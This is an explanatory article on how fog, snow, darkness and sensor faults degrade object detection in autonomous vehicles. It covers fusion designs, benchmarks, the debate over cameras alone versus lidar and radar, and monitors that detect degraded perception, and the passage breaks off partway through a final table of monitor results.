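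Scores can also be too low. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* describes a rule for choosing a threshold from the cost of each kind of error. If a developer would accept λ false alarms to avoid one miss, and a detection has probability p of being real, keeping it costs 1 − p false alarms on average, while dropping it costs λp. The software should therefore keep the detection if

p ≥ 1 / (1 + λ)

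With λ = 10, the threshold is about 9 percent. But in photographs of fog, 17 percent of the detections with an estimated probability near 9 percent were real. Because the estimates were too low, the software would have discarded some detections that the rule would have kept if the probabilities had been correct.

A detector's average confidence across an image is also a poor indicator of how degraded the image is. In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) tested how well detectors' confidence scores distinguished damaged images from clean ones. The best of these scores rated a randomly chosen damaged image as more suspicious than a clean one 53 percent of the time for the mildest damage and 78 percent for the most severe. Guessing would give 50 percent. Becker and colleagues also point out that a badly degraded image may produce no detections.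 The planner then receives the same empty list as it would on an empty road.

### Ten misses in a row

A tracker can bridge a gap of a few frames, so one missed frame rarely causes a crash, but a long run of misses can. Suppose a detector processes ten frames a second and misses a pedestrian in 30 percent of them. If the misses are independent, like rolls of a die, the probability of missing her for a full second is

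0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.000006,

or about 6 in a million. In that second, a car at 50 km/h covers its whole braking distance.

Now suppose that fog causes all the misses. In 30 percent of encounters it hides the pedestrian in every frame, and in the rest the detector finds her in every frame. The miss rate per frame is still 30 percent, but the probability of ten misses in a row is also 30 percent, about 50,000 times higher than if the misses were independent.

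Real roads lie between these extremes. If a quarter of encounters happen in a fog bank where the detector misses 95 percent of frames, and it misses about 8 percent elsewhere, the overall miss rate is again 30 percent. Even if misses within each encounter are independent, the probability of ten misses in a row is about 15 percent, and almost all of that comes from the fog bank.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) works through a similar case with a stopped car ahead. The tracker drops the car after nine consecutive misses, and five more in a row lead to a crash. If the miss rate is 30 percent and misses are assumed to be independent, the probability of 14 in a row is about 5 in 100 million, which would be strong evidence of safety if that assumption were true.

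*The missing link* (2021), which sets out how developers could argue that a perception system is safe, links errors in single frames to dangerous sequences separately for each condition. Rain, for example, can cause errors in the estimated position of an oncoming car over many consecutive frames. Simulations in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), in which a car followed another vehicle, support this emphasis on sequences. Detecting the vehicle in more frames reduced collisions only until the detection rate reached about 75 percent, while the length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect. Most studies of detectors in bad weather report mAP, which does not measure the length of these gaps because it treats each frame separately.

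### How corruption benchmarks work

Researchers would ideally measure fog's effect on a detector by recording the same street with the same traffic in clear air and in several densities of fog. This is rarely possible, so they use software to degrade clear recordings instead. The result may not match real weather, but the objects stay where they were, so the original labels remain valid and any drop in the detector's score comes from the degradation.

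Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich established the method for image classification in 2019 with ImageNet-C. Its standard set has 15 kinds of damage, including electronic noise, several kinds of blur, snow, frost, fog, changes in brightness and contrast, and compression, each at five levels of severity. Claudio Michaelis and colleagues applied the method to object detection in driving scenes the same year. *AegisBench* (2026), which tests detectors for aerial search and rescue, treats their work as its closest model. In 2023, Yinpeng Dong and colleagues introduced benchmarks for 3D detectors, including KITTI-C and nuScenes-C, as *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) recounts. These benchmarks apply 27 kinds of damage to camera and lidar data. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) averages its results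 on them over all five levels of severity.

Researchers usually train a detector on undamaged data, test it on every damaged version and compare the average with its clean score:

relative score = average mAP on damaged data / mAP on clean data

A relative score of 0.75 means that a detector keeps three quarters of its clean performance, but it does not show how good that performance was. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) gives clean KITTI scores of 9 for PGD, which uses only a camera, and 83 for 3DSSD, which uses only lidar. If fog left PGD unaffected and halved 3DSSD's score, PGD would have the better relative score but would still be far worse at finding cars in 3D.

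The average can also hide a complete failure. The three detectors that *AegisBench* tested lost at most 11 percent of their recall in simulated rain but all of it in simulated low light. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) therefore reports each detector's worst result across all kinds of damage. All 61 detectors it covers had very low worst-case scores at the middle level of severity. Most kinds of damage only partly reduced performance, but the detectors failed almost completely on a few that are simulated using the depth of the scene, including fog and two kinds of motion blur. These tests used everyday photographs, so the numbers do not apply directly to driving.

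### What recent scores show and hide

The tests by Mahin and colleagues avoid software damage by using photographs of real weather. The results for YOLO11m, the best of the five detectors in clear weather, are:

| Condition | mAP, four classes | Precision, pedestrians | Recall, pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 0.68 | 75% | 55% |
| Fog | 0.69 | 72% | 45% |
| Rain | 0.52 | 72% | 42% |
| Snow | 0.52 | 81% | 47% |
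| Night | 0.32 | 74% | 36% |

In fog, mAP rose slightly while recall for pedestrians fell by ten percentage points. mAP averages scores across cars, buses, trucks and pedestrians, and better results for buses and trucks offset the drop for pedestrians. The fog result depends on how thick the fog was, which Mahin and colleagues do not report. Precision for pedestrians changed little between clear days and night, so the main problem at night was missed pedestrians rather than false detections.

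The 54 percent drop in mAP at night probably overstates the effect of darkness. The night images contain only 22 trucks and 57 buses, yet these two classes make up half the score. For cars and pedestrians alone, the drop is 27 percent. The clear images also come from American roads and the others from Switzerland, so unfamiliar vehicles, streets and cameras may explain part of the drop. Mahin and colleagues attribute all of it to weather and light, but they did not test the detectors on clear Swiss images, which would have separated the effects of weather and light from those of the different roads and cameras.

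Ranking by relative score would again put the detector that performed worse in bad conditions first. Faster R-CNN kept 80 percent of its clear-weather mAP on average, against 75 percent for YOLO11m, but its average mAP in bad conditions was lower, at 0.45 against 0.51.

None of these figures includes the distance to the missed pedestrians. If a test contains 1,000 pedestrians, 50 of them within 20 metres of the car, a detector that misses 200 has a recall of 80 percent whether all 200 are far down the road or 25 of them are within 20 metres. At 50 km/h, stopping in time depends on detecting the nearby pedestrians. The critical distance grows with speed, as braking alone takes about 35 metres at 80 km/h.

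Many misses are harmless because nothing dangerous is happening at the time. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) estimated from motorway data that only about 20 percent of severe perception errors could lead to a failure of the whole vehicle. A useful test would report recall for each object class, distance and condition, and the length of each run of consecutive misses.

### Are larger or end-to-end networks more robust?

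Larger networks do somewhat better, but size alone has a limited effect. In *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH*, the number of adjustable values in a detector correlated only moderately with its performance on damaged images. The design of the *backbone*, the part of the network that extracts features, seemed to matter more. Transformer backbones, which relate distant parts of an image to each other, generally did better than those built from local filters. The road tests are also consistent with a small effect of size. The medium-sized YOLOv8m kept 75 percent of its clear-weather score, and the smaller YOLOv8n kept 73 percent.

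Pretraining on a huge and varied collection of images has produced larger gains. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a backbone that Meta pretrained this way without human labels. Meta then kept the backbone *frozen*, or unchanged, and trained only a detector on top of it. The combined system set a record on ordinary photographs and had a pronounced lead on COCO-O, a test set that includes drawings and pictures of bad weather.

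The same approach can help *end-to-end* networks, which go from sensor data to a planned path in one trained system. In *The Constant Eye*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to give 2,304 recorded driving scenes ten new appearances each, including heavy rain, heavy snow and dust. The roads and objects stayed almost unchanged, so the right path was the same, but several end-to-end planners drove markedly worse on the altered images. Replacing the planners' backbones with a frozen DINOv3 kept performance stable on appearances that were not in the training data.

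This is good evidence that pretraining helps with unfamiliar appearance, but weaker evidence that it helps in real fog, because the generator was supposed to preserve the objects in each scene, whereas thick fog removes them from the image. *DinoRADE* (2026), which combines DINOv3 with radar, fits this explanation. DINOv3 improved its detection "especially in good weather conditions", and in fog the whole system reached an average precision of 51 percent for 3D pedestrian detection.

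Further training can also undo some of the benefit. In *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models that interpret both images and text and had been trained further on driving data. One of them, RecogDrive, overlooked kerbs and rocks that the general model it was based on had recognised. Mao and colleagues found such losses in many models when they tested them on 1,000 images of rare scenes. Training on several data sets caused less forgetting than training on the same amount of data from one. Freezing part of a model also reduced forgetting, but the model then learned the driving tasks less well.

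End-to-end networks differ widely in how well they plan paths in simulated snow. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) measured how far planned paths strayed from those human drivers had taken. The average error over the next three seconds was 7.7 metres for the network ST-P3, 1.2 metres for UniAD and 1.0 metre for DistillDrive. Their planned paths led to collisions in 6.6, 1.0 and 0.4 percent of cases, respectively.

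A planned path can be close to the human driver's on average and still be unsafe. UniAD's average error was only about a fifth larger than DistillDrive's, but its planned paths led to collisions more than twice as often. A path with an average error of half a metre may pass a parked car safely in one scene and hit a pedestrian in another.

*RoboDriveVLM* (Liao, Qi and colleagues, 2025) compared end-to-end models on recordings with simulated fog, rain, snow, darkness, excessive brightness and motion blur. Models that plan with a language model were more robust than the others in most of these conditions, but Liao and colleagues still do not consider them robust enough. The scores divide each model's path error and collision rate on damaged data by its values on clean data. These ratios can mislead if the clean collision rate is close to zero, because a few extra collisions can then multiply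 it. The tests also used recorded traffic, which cannot react to the planned path.

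## Can other sensors make up for one that is blocked or broken?

A car that loses its lidar still has its cameras, but the network that combines the two may stop finding objects. Whether the remaining sensors can take over depends largely on how engineers built and trained the network. The kind of fault matters too, because a sensor that sends misleading data can do more harm than one that sends nothing.

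### What sensor faults do to the data

Mud on a camera window hides part of the scene, a film of water smears it, and condensation makes it pale and hazy. Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025), in *Descriptor*, simulated these faults, and scratches, in the nuScenes recordings to make a dataset called Occluded nuScenes. They compared the altered images with the originals using a structural similarity score, which is 1 for two identical images. Dirt lowered the score by 0.43 to 0.88, depending on how opaque it was, and water by 0.28 to 0.45. Scratches lowered it by 0.34 and a thin haze by only 0.07. The score measures how different an image looks, so it doesn't show how many objects a detector misses. In their test of a fusion detector, mean average precision (mAP) fell from 56.6 to 48.6 out of 100 on the occluded data.

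In the ROADVIEW demonstration, wet snow clogged a sensor in 8.5 seconds. At that rate, a washer jet that runs once a minute would leave the sensor blocked for more than 50 seconds of every minute. Jets, blasts of air and small wipers remove mud and loose snow, but they cannot repair a scratch, and washer fluid runs out.

Heaters clear condensation and ice, though slowly. Melting a gram of ice takes 334 joules, so a 20-watt heater needs about two and a half minutes to melt a millimetre of ice from a window 10 centimetres square, even if no heat escapes to the wind. At 50 km/h the car travels about 2 kilometres in that time, so it is better to start heating before ice forms.

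Cleaning cannot fix a sensor that points the wrong way. If a camera turns by 1 degree, objects 50 metres away appear to shift by about 90 centimetres, which is more than the width of a pedestrian. *MambaFusion* (Narayanan, Sai and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which the alignment between sensors drifted by 0.5 to 2 degrees in use. It tests the effect on a detector that fuses cameras and lidar, using the nuScenes detection score, which combines mAP with errors in position, size, direction and speed. Turning the cameras by 1 degree and moving them by 10 centimetres lowered the score from 73.2 to 67.9. A module that learns to line up the data from the two sensors reduced the loss from 5.3 points to 3.2.

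Late data has a similar effect. If two cars drive towards each other, each at 50 km/h, a camera image that arrives a tenth of a second late shows the other car almost 3 metres from where the lidar detects it.

A lidar can also lose part of its data. *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared many detectors on nuScenes recordings with artificial faults. One version of BEVFusion, a widely used detector that fuses cameras and lidar, had a mean average precision (mAP) of 68.5 with intact data. The score fell to 46.4 when the lidar kept only 4 of its 32 beams, and to 22.0 when it covered only the 120 degrees in front of the car. Simulated mud on the camera images lowered the score only to 64.8, so the detector relied far more on the lidar than on the cameras.

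### How a network combines its sensors

Most recent fusion detectors build a shared overhead map of the surroundings. In MambaFusion, the map is a grid of 200 by 200 cells, each half a metre wide, with the car in the middle. The network fills each cell with features, which are lists of numbers describing what the sensors recorded there.

Lidar data is easy to place on the grid because every point has a measured position. The network groups nearby points into small boxes, computes features for each box and flattens them onto the grid. Camera images don't include measured distances, so the network estimates how likely each distance is for each small patch of the image, then spreads the patch's features along the line of sight according to those estimates. If the estimated distance to a pedestrian is off by 5 metres, the pedestrian's camera features end up ten cells away from the lidar points.

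The network then merges the two maps. The simplest method puts the camera and lidar numbers for each cell side by side and passes them through a learned filter. A *decoder* turns the merged map into objects with positions, classes and scores. Many decoders use a fixed set of *queries*. Each query gathers features from around one place, and the decoder uses them to predict whether an object is there.

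Engineers can instead run a separate detector for each sensor and combine the lists of objects at the end. A failed sensor then affects only its own list, but weak evidence gets lost. If a camera detector and a radar detector each give a pedestrian a score of 0.4, a threshold of 0.5 removes her from both lists, even though the combined evidence might have been enough to detect her.

### Why a network comes to depend on one sensor

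Suppose a fused detector adds up its evidence for a pedestrian as

z = c + l − 3

where c comes from the camera features and l from the lidar features. In clear weather she gives c = 1 and l = 4, so z is 2 and her score is 0.88. If the cameras fail, z drops to 1 and the score to 0.73, and the software still keeps the detection. If the lidar fails, z is −2 and the score 0.12, so the software discards her even though the cameras still show her.

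Training tends to produce this imbalance. Lidar gives the exact positions that the labels specify, so the network learns to use it early. Training corrects the network in proportion to its remaining error. Once the lidar features have raised a real pedestrian's score to 0.95, the corrections to the camera features are based on an error of only 0.05.

In *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) measured how losing a sensor affects BEVFusion, a detector that combines cameras and lidar. Its mAP fell from 66.9 to 56.2 without cameras and to 0.0 without lidar. A detector that they trained on cameras alone scored 32.6 on the same recordings, so the images still held a lot of usable information. Several other fusion detectors in the comparison also scored at or near zero without lidar. In some designs, the network also uses lidar to place the camera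 features on the map, so a lidar failure spoils the camera features too.

Even if a network scores zero in these tests, a car that detects that its lidar has failed can switch to a separate camera-only network, though this second network must also be developed and tested. Partial faults are harder to handle this way because some of the lidar data is still good.

Systems that combine cameras and radar, by contrast, depend more on the camera. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, disturbed one sensor at a time in five systems that detect objects or estimate distances. They treated the disturbances as attacks, but some, such as blur, also resemble dirt on a lens. Even moderate camera disturbances severely reduced performance, while radar disturbances had smaller effects, especially on object detection. The systems draw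 mostly on the dense camera features and filter the sparse radar points heavily. This protects them against a faulty radar, but also means the radar may contribute little when the camera fails.

### Training a network to work without a sensor

The simplest remedy is to remove a random sensor from some of the training examples, so that the network cannot reduce its error by relying on lidar alone. Zhang and colleagues tried this with BEVFusion, removing the lidar from a quarter of the examples and the cameras from another quarter. Its mAP without lidar rose from 0 to 12.1, but its mAP with all sensors working fell from 66.9 to 56.1.

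Training in stages gave much better results. Grace-BEV starts from a network that already detects objects with cameras alone. It then learns to mix camera features placed with the help of lidar and camera features placed without it, and finally trains all parts together. Its mAP without lidar was 32.8, almost the same as the camera-only detector's 32.6. Training everything together from the beginning gave 4.8.

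Park and colleagues separated the sensors further in a system called MoME. It has three decoders, one for lidar features, one for camera features and one for both. For each query, a small network called a router uses the features around the query's location to pick one of the three decoders. If mud covers the left side of a camera, the router can send queries on that side to the lidar decoder and the rest to the decoder that uses both sensors. The researchers trained the router on examples labelled with the correct decoder. A third of the examples lacked lidar data, a third lacked camera data and a third had both.

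The router handled complete failures well, sending 92 percent of queries to the camera decoder when the lidar was missing and all of them to the lidar decoder when the cameras were missing. With lidar data only from in front of the car, MoME scored 50.6, against 43.9 for CMT, an earlier detector also trained with missing sensors. Choosing one decoder per query added only 4 milliseconds to CMT's processing time of 270 milliseconds.

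In simulated fog, however, the router sent 99 percent of queries to the decoder that uses both sensors, compared with 94 percent in clear conditions. It had learned to detect missing data, but fog degrades data without removing it. MoME still scored slightly higher than CMT in fog (67.9 against 66.3), though switching away from a weakened sensor cannot explain much of that gain.

A network can also give each sensor a weight that changes from place to place. For each cell of the map, MambaFusion estimates an uncertainty (a variance, σ²) for the camera features C and the lidar features L, and combines them as

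F = (g · C/σ_C² + (1 − g) · L/σ_L²) / (g/σ_C² + (1 − g)/σ_L²)

The gate g is a number between 0 and 1 that a small network computes from signs of reliability, such as the number of lidar points and the distance from the car. With g = 0.5, a camera variance of 4 and a lidar variance of 1, the camera gets 20 percent of the weight. If fog raises the lidar variance to 16, the camera gets 80 percent. The method works only if the estimated variance rises in fog, but the network learns to estimate it from recordings that contain little fog.

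MambaFusion also dropped sensors at random in training. It kept 85.2 percent of its mAP without cameras and 67.3 percent without lidar. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that this preserves essential safety margins, but mAP cannot establish that because it does not measure how close the missed objects are to the vehicle.

These are the mAP scores on nuScenes, as each team reported them:

| Detector | All sensors | No cameras | No lidar |
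|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 66.9 | 56.2 | 0.0 |
| BEVFusion, random dropping only | 56.1 | 44.1 | 12.1 |
| BEVFusion with Grace-BEV | 68.3 | 63.6 | 32.8 |
| MoME | 71.2 | 63.6 | 42.5 |
| MambaFusion (from the percentages) | 74.9 | about 64 | about 50 |

All three newer systems avoid the collapse without losing accuracy when every sensor works. The rows are not a fair ranking, though, because the detectors use different image networks and MambaFusion also combines eight frames over time.

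Sensors cannot make up for one another when they all drop out at once, for example because of a brief electronic fault. *ModalPatch* (Li, Ma and Li, 2026) fills such gaps by predicting the missing features from up to six earlier frames. The test deleted camera and lidar data independently, so with 30 percent of each missing, both were gone in 9 percent of frames. In this test, the mean average precision (mAP) of the detector CMT fell from 70.1 to 42.9, and ModalPatch raised it to 58.8 without retraining the detector.

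Prediction can fill a short gap for objects the car has already seen, but it cannot reveal a pedestrian who steps out during the gap. Lost frames, like missed detections, are also easier to handle when they occur independently. A loose cable or a patch of mud can remove hundreds of frames in a row, and predictions based on earlier predictions become less accurate with each frame.

### When one storm degrades several sensors

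Most of these tests delete or alter one sensor's data in recordings made in good conditions and leave the other sensors' data unchanged. But a snowstorm can cover the camera, weaken the lidar's pulses and add false points to the point cloud at the same time.

Zhang and colleagues came closer to this by simulating weather that degrades cameras and lidar together at five levels of severity. In snow, BEVFusion's mAP fell from 59.4 at the mildest level to 28.1 at the third and 0.5 at the fifth. Grace-BEV raised these scores to 61.0, 31.8 and 2.5, but performance still collapsed in the heaviest snow. At the fourth level, BEVFusion scored 7.0, while CenterPoint, an older detector that uses only lidar, scored 11.9. A detector can therefore do worse with a badly degraded camera than with no camera, though the two networks also differ in other ways.

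MambaFusion was also weakest in simulated snow, where it lost 13 percent of its clear-weather mAP. A competing method, RoboFusion, lost 4 percent and scored higher in snow. Narayanan and colleagues attribute MambaFusion's drop to snow degrading both sensors at once.

Tests on real weather are more informative. Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, used K-Radar, a set of recordings with cameras, lidar and 4D radar in rain, sleet, fog and snow. They sorted its 58 sequences by the state of the camera image: 21 were clean, 28 partly covered and 9 completely covered. They then added a camera to L4DR, an existing detector that fuses lidar and radar. The table gives the average precision for cars, with boxes compared from above:

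| Camera image | Lidar and radar | Camera added | Camera added with RAF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 77.0 | 80.2 | 80.4 |
| Partly covered | 78.4 | 78.1 | 82.1 |
| Completely covered | 59.0 | 55.6 | 59.0 |

A useless camera lowered the score by 3.4 points, and RAF recovered the loss by estimating how reliable each part of the image is and giving less weight to the unreliable parts. To train it, the researchers labelled whole images as clean, partly covered or completely covered. The system learned that image features should match the lidar and radar features at the same place when the image is clean but not when it is covered, and from these matches it learned to mark bad regions within partly covered images.

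When the weighting was learned from detection errors alone, without the labels, the overall score fell from 78.6 to 76.4, which is lower than with no weighting at all. Other systems may have the same problem if they rely on a network to learn which sensor to trust without such labels. RAF is also limited because it rates only the camera, not the lidar or radar.

Adding radar does not automatically help either. In a test on real fog recordings from lorries, Yazgan and colleagues added radar to a lidar detector trained in clear weather, and its average precision fell slightly, from 25.8 to 24.5. It rose to 33.8 when the network used the radar's speed measurements to pick out moving objects and combine several radar frames. The test covered only the detection of cars, and all the foggy scenes were on motorways.

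A car might also use sensors on other vehicles. When visibility is 50 metres, a pedestrian is almost invisible to a car 60 metres away but keeps about 40 percent of her contrast for a car 15 metres away. Yazgan and colleagues simulated up to five cars sharing data over distances of up to 70 metres. In fog and with little traffic, the average precision of a system that shares camera and lidar data fell from 67 to 33, while one that shares camera and radar data stayed at about 65. The simulated fog did not affect the radar, and every system shared data, so the result reflects the choice of sensor more than the benefit of sharing. Delays in sharing also add errors. At 50 km/h a car moves almost 3 metres in 200 milliseconds, and the system that did best with instant messages was no longer the best when messages took that long to arrive. Shared sensing can add to a car's own sensors but not replace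 them, because a driver cannot count on a suitably equipped car being nearby.

### Should a car rely on cameras alone?

Tesla, unlike Waymo, relies on cameras alone. It began removing radar from its cars in 2021. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has made three main arguments for this approach.

The first is that extra sensors create ambiguity. In August 2025 Musk wrote on X that lidar and radar reduce safety because the car has to choose which reading to use when they disagree with the cameras. The tests above partly support this. Adding a covered camera to a detector that used lidar and radar made it perform worse, and adding radar to a lidar detector made it slightly worse until the researchers changed how the network used the radar data.

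Adding a second sensor can make an estimate worse if the software underestimates that sensor's error. Suppose a camera estimates the distance to a car with a typical error of 2 metres, and radar with an error of 0.5 metres. If the errors are independent and the software weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance, the combined error is 0.49 metres, slightly better than radar alone. Now suppose fog raises the camera's error to 10 metres but the software still uses 2. The combined error rises to 0.75 metres, which is worse than radar alone. If the software uses the correct camera error, the combined error is about 0.5 metres, the same as radar alone.

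Conflicting readings do make it unclear which sensor to trust, but this is a problem of estimating reliability, and RAF shows that training can reduce it. Removing the second sensor also removes a useful warning, because when radar detects a car that the camera does not show, the disagreement is a sign that something is wrong. Comparing several cameras can reveal mud on one lens, but fog affects them all in the same way. Musk also blamed sensor conflict for keeping Waymo's cars off motorways, but they have since started driving on them.

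Musk's second argument is that people drive by sight, on roads designed for eyes and brains, so cameras and a good enough neural network should be enough. This is plausible in clear conditions. In fog, people slow down, and some still crash. A camera-only car can match a careful driver in fog only if it also detects that its cameras can no longer see far enough and slows down in time.

Benchmarks give more limited evidence of whether one sensor can make up for another than they might seem to. On nuScenes as a whole, the camera-only detector BEVFormer scores about 42 and the lidar-only CenterPoint about 59. On the night recordings, Park and colleagues report scores of 21 for BEVFormer, 35 for CenterPoint and 43 for MoME, which uses both sensors. CenterPoint's score falls by 40 percent at night, nearly as much as BEVFormer's 49 percent, even though darkness does not weaken lidar, so the night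 scenes must be harder for other reasons as well. These research networks were also trained on far less data than a company with millions of cars can collect, and their scores depend on exact 3D positions, which a driver does not always need.

The third argument, which Musk made on an earnings call in April 2025, is that the sun does not blind Tesla's cameras because the company uses "direct photon counting". In an ordinary camera, a processor turns the sensor's raw brightness values into a picture that looks good to people, but this processing can wash out detail near the sun. Tesla feeds the raw values to its network instead. Raw data can hold more detail, since a 12-bit value distinguishes 4,096 levels of brightness and an 8-bit value only 256.

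Raw pixel values cannot restore detail lost in saturated pixels or remove veiling glare. Using them should therefore help with moderate glare but do little against direct sun on a dirty window. NHTSA's investigation of Tesla crashes in glare and dust suggests the problem is not fully solved, although crashes alone do not show how often the cameras worked in those conditions.

Physics and tests in real weather both support using lidar and radar. Lidar works in the dark, and radar loses little in fog. In the *RAF* tests, adding lidar to CRN, a detector that uses cameras and radar, raised its average precision by 31 points in normal weather, 27 in rain and 21 in fog, but only 12 in sleet and 9 in heavy snow. The test favours sensors that measure distance directly, such as lidar, because it requires boxes that closely match each car's position.

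K-Radar is evidence against the general claim that extra sensors make perception worse. Its comparison did not include Tesla's system, so it does not show whether Tesla's own cameras and networks are good enough. The evidence for adding radar is strongest in fog, where cameras and lidar both lose range, and the evidence for adding lidar is strongest in darkness and glare. In heavy snow, even the best combination in the *RAF* tests, with all three kinds of sensor, reached an average precision of 60, compared with 82 in normal weather.

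## Can a vehicle tell when it can no longer see well enough?

Even the best combination of sensors finds far fewer cars in heavy snow than in normal weather, so a vehicle also needs software that recognizes when its sensing has become too poor. In fog, a car with a mediocre object detector that correctly estimates how far it can see and slows down to match can be safer than a car with a better detector that keeps driving at the speed limit after fog has halved its range.

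### How visibility limits speed

The distance a car needs to stop from speed v is

d = vt + v²/2a

where t is the time before the brakes act and a is the deceleration. Solving for v gives the highest speed at which the car can stop within distance d:

v = a · (√(t² + 2d/a) − t)

With 60 metres of visibility, a vehicle that reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 metres per second squared can travel at up to about 20 metres per second, or 73 km/h, and still stop within the distance it can see. On a wet road where it can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, the limit is about 60 km/h.

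Both figures are too high, because a dark object at the limit of visibility keeps only 5 percent of its contrast. If a detector needs 30 percent of the contrast to find a pedestrian, it can find her only within 24 metres in this fog, and the maximum speed on a dry road drops to 38 km/h. The speed should therefore depend on the detector's range, which is shorter than the visibility and varies with the object.

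### Why a missed car looks like an empty road

If a detector misses the only car ahead, the planner receives an empty list of objects, as it would on an empty road. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) calls such failures silent.

The raw data can be ambiguous too. A lidar pulse that does not come back may have gone into the sky, hit a very dark car or faded in fog. *Fog-FWL* points out that real fog is patchy, so a single dense bank can hide a car from the lidar.

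Software therefore has to look for indirect signs, such as no longer detecting things that are present on almost any road. If a lidar normally receives echoes from the road surface up to 50 metres away and now receives none beyond 15 metres, its range has probably shrunk, whether or not there is a car ahead.

### Detecting dirt and estimating visibility

Dirt on a camera is one of the easier problems to detect, because it stays in the same place in the image while the scene moves. Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025), in *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, trained networks to label each pixel as clear, transparent, semi-transparent or opaque. The best of nine designs labelled 94.0 percent of pixels correctly. An older method that classifies small tiles of the image reached 87.4 percent, though on a larger data set that is not fully public.

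The public data set, Woodscape, has only 5,000 images, and its labels are unreliable. Beránek and colleagues found 685 images with clear errors, 519 with ambiguous labels and about 1,375 with inconsistent ones. The original split put frames from the same short sequence into both the training and the test data, which inflates a network's test scores. Beránek and colleagues fixed the split but did not correct the test labels. Pixel accuracy also does not show how often a car with a clean lens would raise a false alarm.

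Fog calls for a different measurement. If a camera records the contrast of similar lane markings at two known distances, software can calculate the extinction coefficient β from the exponential law:

β = ln(C1/C2) / (d2 − d1)

Suppose the contrast is 0.40 at 10 metres and 0.20 at 25 metres. Then β is 0.046 per metre, and the visibility, 3/β, is about 65 metres. The method fails if the farther markings are more worn or if there are no markings. Some systems skip the calculation and use a threshold. *FIRE-LIVWO* (2026), a system that tracks a vehicle's position, gives the camera less weight or stops using it when smoke or dust lowers the contrast too far.

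Two signs of fog in lidar data are false points near the sensor and a shorter range. *FogDrive* simulates both at visibilities of about 165, 100 and 50 metres, so engineers can check a visibility estimate against the known value. But an estimate based on echoes from the first few metres of air cannot reveal a fog bank 40 metres ahead.

A lidar can also fail in more than one way in the same conditions. *When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over* (2026) describes tests in dense smoke. A network had learned what normal lidar data looks like, and the software switched to radar when the data departed from that pattern for long enough. In a round tunnel, however, the lidar measurements went stale, and a separate check on their age triggered the switch. A monitor that checks only the content of the data could miss this, because old data can look normal.

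### Uncertainty and unfamiliar input

An *ensemble* is a group of networks trained on the same task from different random starting points. If five networks score a shape at 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3, the standard deviation is 0.31, and this disagreement is a sign that the average score is unreliable. If fog hides a pedestrian so well that all five score her at 0.05, they agree perfectly, as they would on an empty road, so there is no sign of a problem. Five networks also need about five times as much computing as one.

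A single network can estimate its own uncertainty with less computation. In *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) tested two networks that estimate uncertainty for each pixel, and averaged the values over each image. Both networks were trained on clear-weather street scenes. When the threshold was low enough to catch 95 percent of the unfamiliar images, about 90 percent or more of the normal images also triggered an alarm. One network usually gave lower uncertainty values for real fog, rain, snow and night than for clear days.

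Schmidt and colleagues had much more success with a test for unfamiliar input. They ran every training image through the network, averaged the features from its inner layers and recorded where the results clustered. A new image counts as unfamiliar if its features fall far from these clusters. At the same 95 percent detection rate for photographs of real bad weather, the test wrongly flagged only 0.3 percent of normal images.

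This result is less useful than it sounds, because the test picked out images from ordinary roads in India almost as well as those taken in bad weather. The bad-weather photographs also came from other places and cameras, so the test may have responded partly to those differences. A car that relied on it to decide when to stop could therefore stop in unfamiliar cities even when visibility was good.

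The test detected simulated fog well only when it was fairly thick, even though the streets and cameras stayed the same. Light fog was hard to detect but barely reduced the networks' accuracy, so many of those misses may not matter. Small blemishes are a bigger concern, because the test did not reliably detect blocks of white pixels that covered less than 0.7 percent of the image. In a 2-megapixel image, that is a square about 120 pixels wide, large enough to hide a pedestrian 20 metres away.

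### Predicting what the detector will miss

The unfamiliarity of a scene is only a rough guide to whether a detector will fail, because detectors also miss people in ordinary scenes. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) trained a monitor on images labelled by whether a detector had found everyone in them. The monitor compares the detector's features with those of DINO, a general image network, and rejects the image if they do not match as they usually do when the detector finds everyone.

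On everyday photographs, with the threshold set for 5 percent false alarms, the detector found 84.5 percent of the people in images the monitor accepted, compared with 64.3 percent in all images. Three tests for unfamiliar input were barely better than guessing at telling good images from bad ones in these photographs. In bad weather, the monitor raised the share of people found only from 66.1 to 71.4 percent, so the detector still missed more than a quarter of the people in images the monitor accepted.

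Yatbaz and colleagues built a monitor that does a similar job for lidar. It summarises activity in the detector's inner layers over four frames and predicts whether the detector has missed a road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide in front of the car. On nuScenes, it rated a random frame with a miss as more likely to contain one than a random frame without a miss 70 percent of the time. Using the detector's highest confidence score instead did worse than guessing, probably because frames with misses tend to contain more objects, which gives more chances of a high score.

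*Lost in Fog* (2026) tested another signal, using driving models that write a short explanation of what they are doing. The study raised an alarm when added fog changed the explanation, which was intended to catch cases where the fog also moved the planned path by more than 5 metres. The method needs a clear version of the same scene for comparison, which a car in real fog does not have.

| Monitor | Conditions | Problems caught | False alarms |
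|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and colleagues, unfamiliar images | Simulated fog, 600 m visibility | 95% | 84% |
| | Simulated fog, 300 m | 95% | 45% |
| | Simulated fog, 150 m | 95% | 7% |
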